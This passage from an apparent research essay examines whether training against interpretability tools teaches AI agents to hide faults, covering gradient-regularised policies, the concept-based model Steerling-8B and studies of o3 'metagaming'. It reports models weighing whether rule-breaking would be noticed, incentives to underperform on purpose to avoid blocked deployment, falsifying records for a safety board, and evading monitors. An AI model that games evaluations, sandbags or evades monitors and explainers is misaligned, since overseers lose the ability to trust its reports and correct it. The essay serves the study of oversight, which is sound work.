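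Anders and colleagues proved that misleading gradient maps exist for almost any classifier, but not that training can reach them. In the lending example, the loophole is easy to reach because every small step towards the curve lowers the penalty. A loophole that required several changes at once, each useless without the others, would be harder to reach. But needing coordinated changes doesn't guarantee safety. The code that a selector and predictor share is useless until both have learned it, yet ordinary training produced such codes on handwritten digits.

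*Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* suggests that Goodfire's approach avoids the usual problem of teaching an agent to hide its faults, because it decomposes the gradient instead of penalising thoughts that a detector has flagged. Goodfire's *Intentional Design* describes the company's aim as guiding training by understanding what the model is learning. This could steer an agent away from a fault before the fault develops. But the agent's final parameters still depend on what the interpretability tool finds in each update, so any error in the tool affects what the agent learns.

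Byrnes proposes a different safeguard, modelled on the human brain. In his simplified account, beliefs and desires are separate systems that learn from different signals. A person can feel sympathy just from believing that a distant friend is suffering, so something in the brain must read the beliefs and turn them into a reward. That reward changes what the person wants but does not directly rewrite the beliefs, so it creates no direct pressure to make them unreadable. In an agent designed this way, the training signal would not reach the part that the explainer reads.

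Current language models have no such division, and Byrnes identifies a gap even in the ideal case. Suppose an agent already has two deceptive plans, one that sets off a detector and one that doesn't. The reward cannot create the undetected plan, but if the agent happens to try that plan, the reward makes the agent more likely to try it again. A plan that partly avoids detection could also lead to one that avoids it completely.

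### A policy trained to have readable gradients

Some developers train models on their explanations to make the explanations more useful. Madsen and colleagues (2024) describe this as an emerging alternative to explaining a finished model or restricting its design. *Policy Distillation with Selective Input Gradient Regularization for Efficient Interpretability* (Xing, Nagata and colleagues, 2022) applies it to game-playing and driving agents. Gradient maps of such agents are fast to compute but often too noisy to read. Blurring parts of the image produces much clearer maps, but computing them takes too long for use in a moving car.

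The researchers computed blur maps for an existing policy on 1,000 to 10,000 recorded states, depending on the task. They then trained a new network with the loss

L = (1/N) × sum of Gᵢ over features where Bᵢ ≤ λ + α × KL(old policy ‖ new policy)

Here Gᵢ is feature i's importance in the new network's gradient map, Bᵢ is its importance in the old policy's blur map, and N is the number of features. Both maps range from 0 to 1. The first part of the loss, averaged over the recorded states, penalises gradients only where blurring made little difference. The second part, weighted by α, penalises the new policy for acting differently from the old one. Suppose three objects have blur values of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.05 and gradient values of 0.7, 1.0 and 0.6. With λ = 0.1, only the third object counts towards the first part of the loss, which is 0.6/3 = 0.2.

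In one task, a red agent had to fetch a green object and ignore two other objects. The old policy always succeeded, but its gradient maps also highlighted irrelevant parts of the room. In the published examples, the new policy's maps highlighted only the agent and the green object. Xing and colleagues report that the new policies still performed well on all three tasks.

All three premises hold in this case by design, and training changed the map but left the actions about the same. Whether that corrupts the explanation depends on the training target. The blur maps came from running the old policy on altered inputs, so they contain evidence about what affected its actions. The new policies were also harder to disrupt with adversarial changes to the input, which suggests that training changed how they respond to irrelevant features as well as the maps.

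But the new network is a different agent, and the loss compares its map with the old policy's blur map. To test whether the new map is faithful, an analyst should blur the new policy's inputs and check the map against the results. Xing and colleagues also mention that experts' annotations could replace the blur maps as the target. The map would then show what experts expect to matter, whether or not it matters to the agent. A lender could use the same loss with a target that leaves out group membership.

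### Building the explanation into the prediction

Another way to block the argument is to make the explanation part of the computation, so that the agent can't change one without affecting the other. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues did this in Steerling-8B, a language model with about eight billion parameters (*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, 2026). They compiled over 33,000 concepts that people can understand and used them to label more than a trillion tokens of text. The model then learned to predict the concepts along with the text.

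An ordinary language model turns its final hidden state directly into a score for each possible next token. Steerling-8B first passes the state through a layer that expresses it as a sum of known concepts, unnamed ones and a remainder. Since the last step is linear, the score is an exact sum too:

score of a token = contributions of known concepts + contributions of unnamed concepts + remainder

Suppose the score for "refused" is 4.0, of which 2.5 comes from a concept for debt, 0.5 from one for employment and 1.0 from unnamed concepts and the remainder. If a developer removes the debt concept at this layer, the score falls to 1.5. The explanation correctly predicts that change because the model computes its output from these numbers.

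Training for interpretability reduced performance only modestly. Steerling-8B came within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. In tests across three orders of magnitude of computation, the disadvantage did not grow with scale, and larger models predicted concepts more accurately and relied less on the remainder. Training for interpretability and training for capability seem to have worked together here.

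An explanation can mislead even when its contributions sum exactly to the output. The same total of 4.0 could come from 0.5 for debt and 2.5 for employment, so the output alone does not determine the contributions. The concept labels narrow the possibilities, but only as far as the model learns them. The sum also doesn't explain why the debt concept was active. A conventional network computes the concept's activation from the text and could in principle raise it for members of the protected group. Madsen and colleagues (2024) had warned of this problem in earlier designs, which made one part of a network readable but left black-box components in the rest. In attention-based models, for instance, the attention weights are easy to read, but they apply to representations in which the network has already mixed several words together.

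### What shaping by choice would require

The argument so far does not require the agent to have any information about its explainer. To shape explanations deliberately, an agent must know of the explainer, be able to affect what the explainer produces, and have a reason to do so.

There is good evidence that some models represent that they are being checked. OpenAI uses the term *metagaming* for reasoning about how a scenario is graded, rewarded or monitored when this isn't part of the scenario's own story. Its researchers studied a part of the reasoning model o3's training that came before any safety training. Over that period, the share of cases in which the model mentioned that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent on such tests, although the training included no alignment tasks. Metagaming overall increased on both alignment and capability tests. In at least one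 test, it rose while the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase.

In one case, a model had instructions not to use code for its calculations. It considered whether anyone would find out, reasoned that a reader could see the code it ran while thinking, and decided to comply. The model was adapting to a monitor of its actions. To influence an account of its activations, an agent would need information about a much less familiar tool. The natural language autoencoder's account of Claude Mythos Preview was also about a grader of its code.

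The evidence about ability is weaker. Models have had limited control over their written reasoning, although some kinds of training increase it. In experiments, some models have evaded monitors, often after researchers instructed or trained them to try. Evading a monitor of text or actions does not show that a model could control what a probe or an activation oracle finds, because the model would have to change its internal states in the right way while still doing its task.

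OpenAI tested how o3's reasoning responded to incentives. In one scenario, the model learned that a high score on a set of questions would prevent its deployment, which gave it a reason to do badly on purpose. In a second version, a low score would prevent deployment. Remarks about being evaluated increased over training only in the first version, so the model's attention to evaluation depended on what was at stake. But an agent with a reason to change its behavior may not do so. Another scenario tested whether the model would give a safety board false copies of its survey answers. Reasoning about oversight became more common, but the rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it began. The agent that Lee and colleagues tested did not shorten its list of claims either, even when its score made up most of the objective.

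A single agent would have to meet all these conditions at once, and meet them for an explainer in particular. OpenAI found that metagaming was rare in real use. Manual review confirmed it in about 0.01 per cent of a sample of internal conversations with its coding tool and about 0.03 per cent of the assistant's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. None of the confirmed cases showed awareness of the deployment environment.

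A low rate of metagaming may be hard to interpret if models stop writing down their reasoning about the grader. In a test of whether the model would falsify records to avoid a penalty, metagaming fell from 54.9 per cent of samples at the end of capability training to 2.7 per cent in the deployed model, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had learned to leave its reasoning about the grader unwritten. It warns that training against written reasoning or probes could make models better at avoiding detection, so it is using the reasoning that models still write down to check other ways of detecting metagaming.
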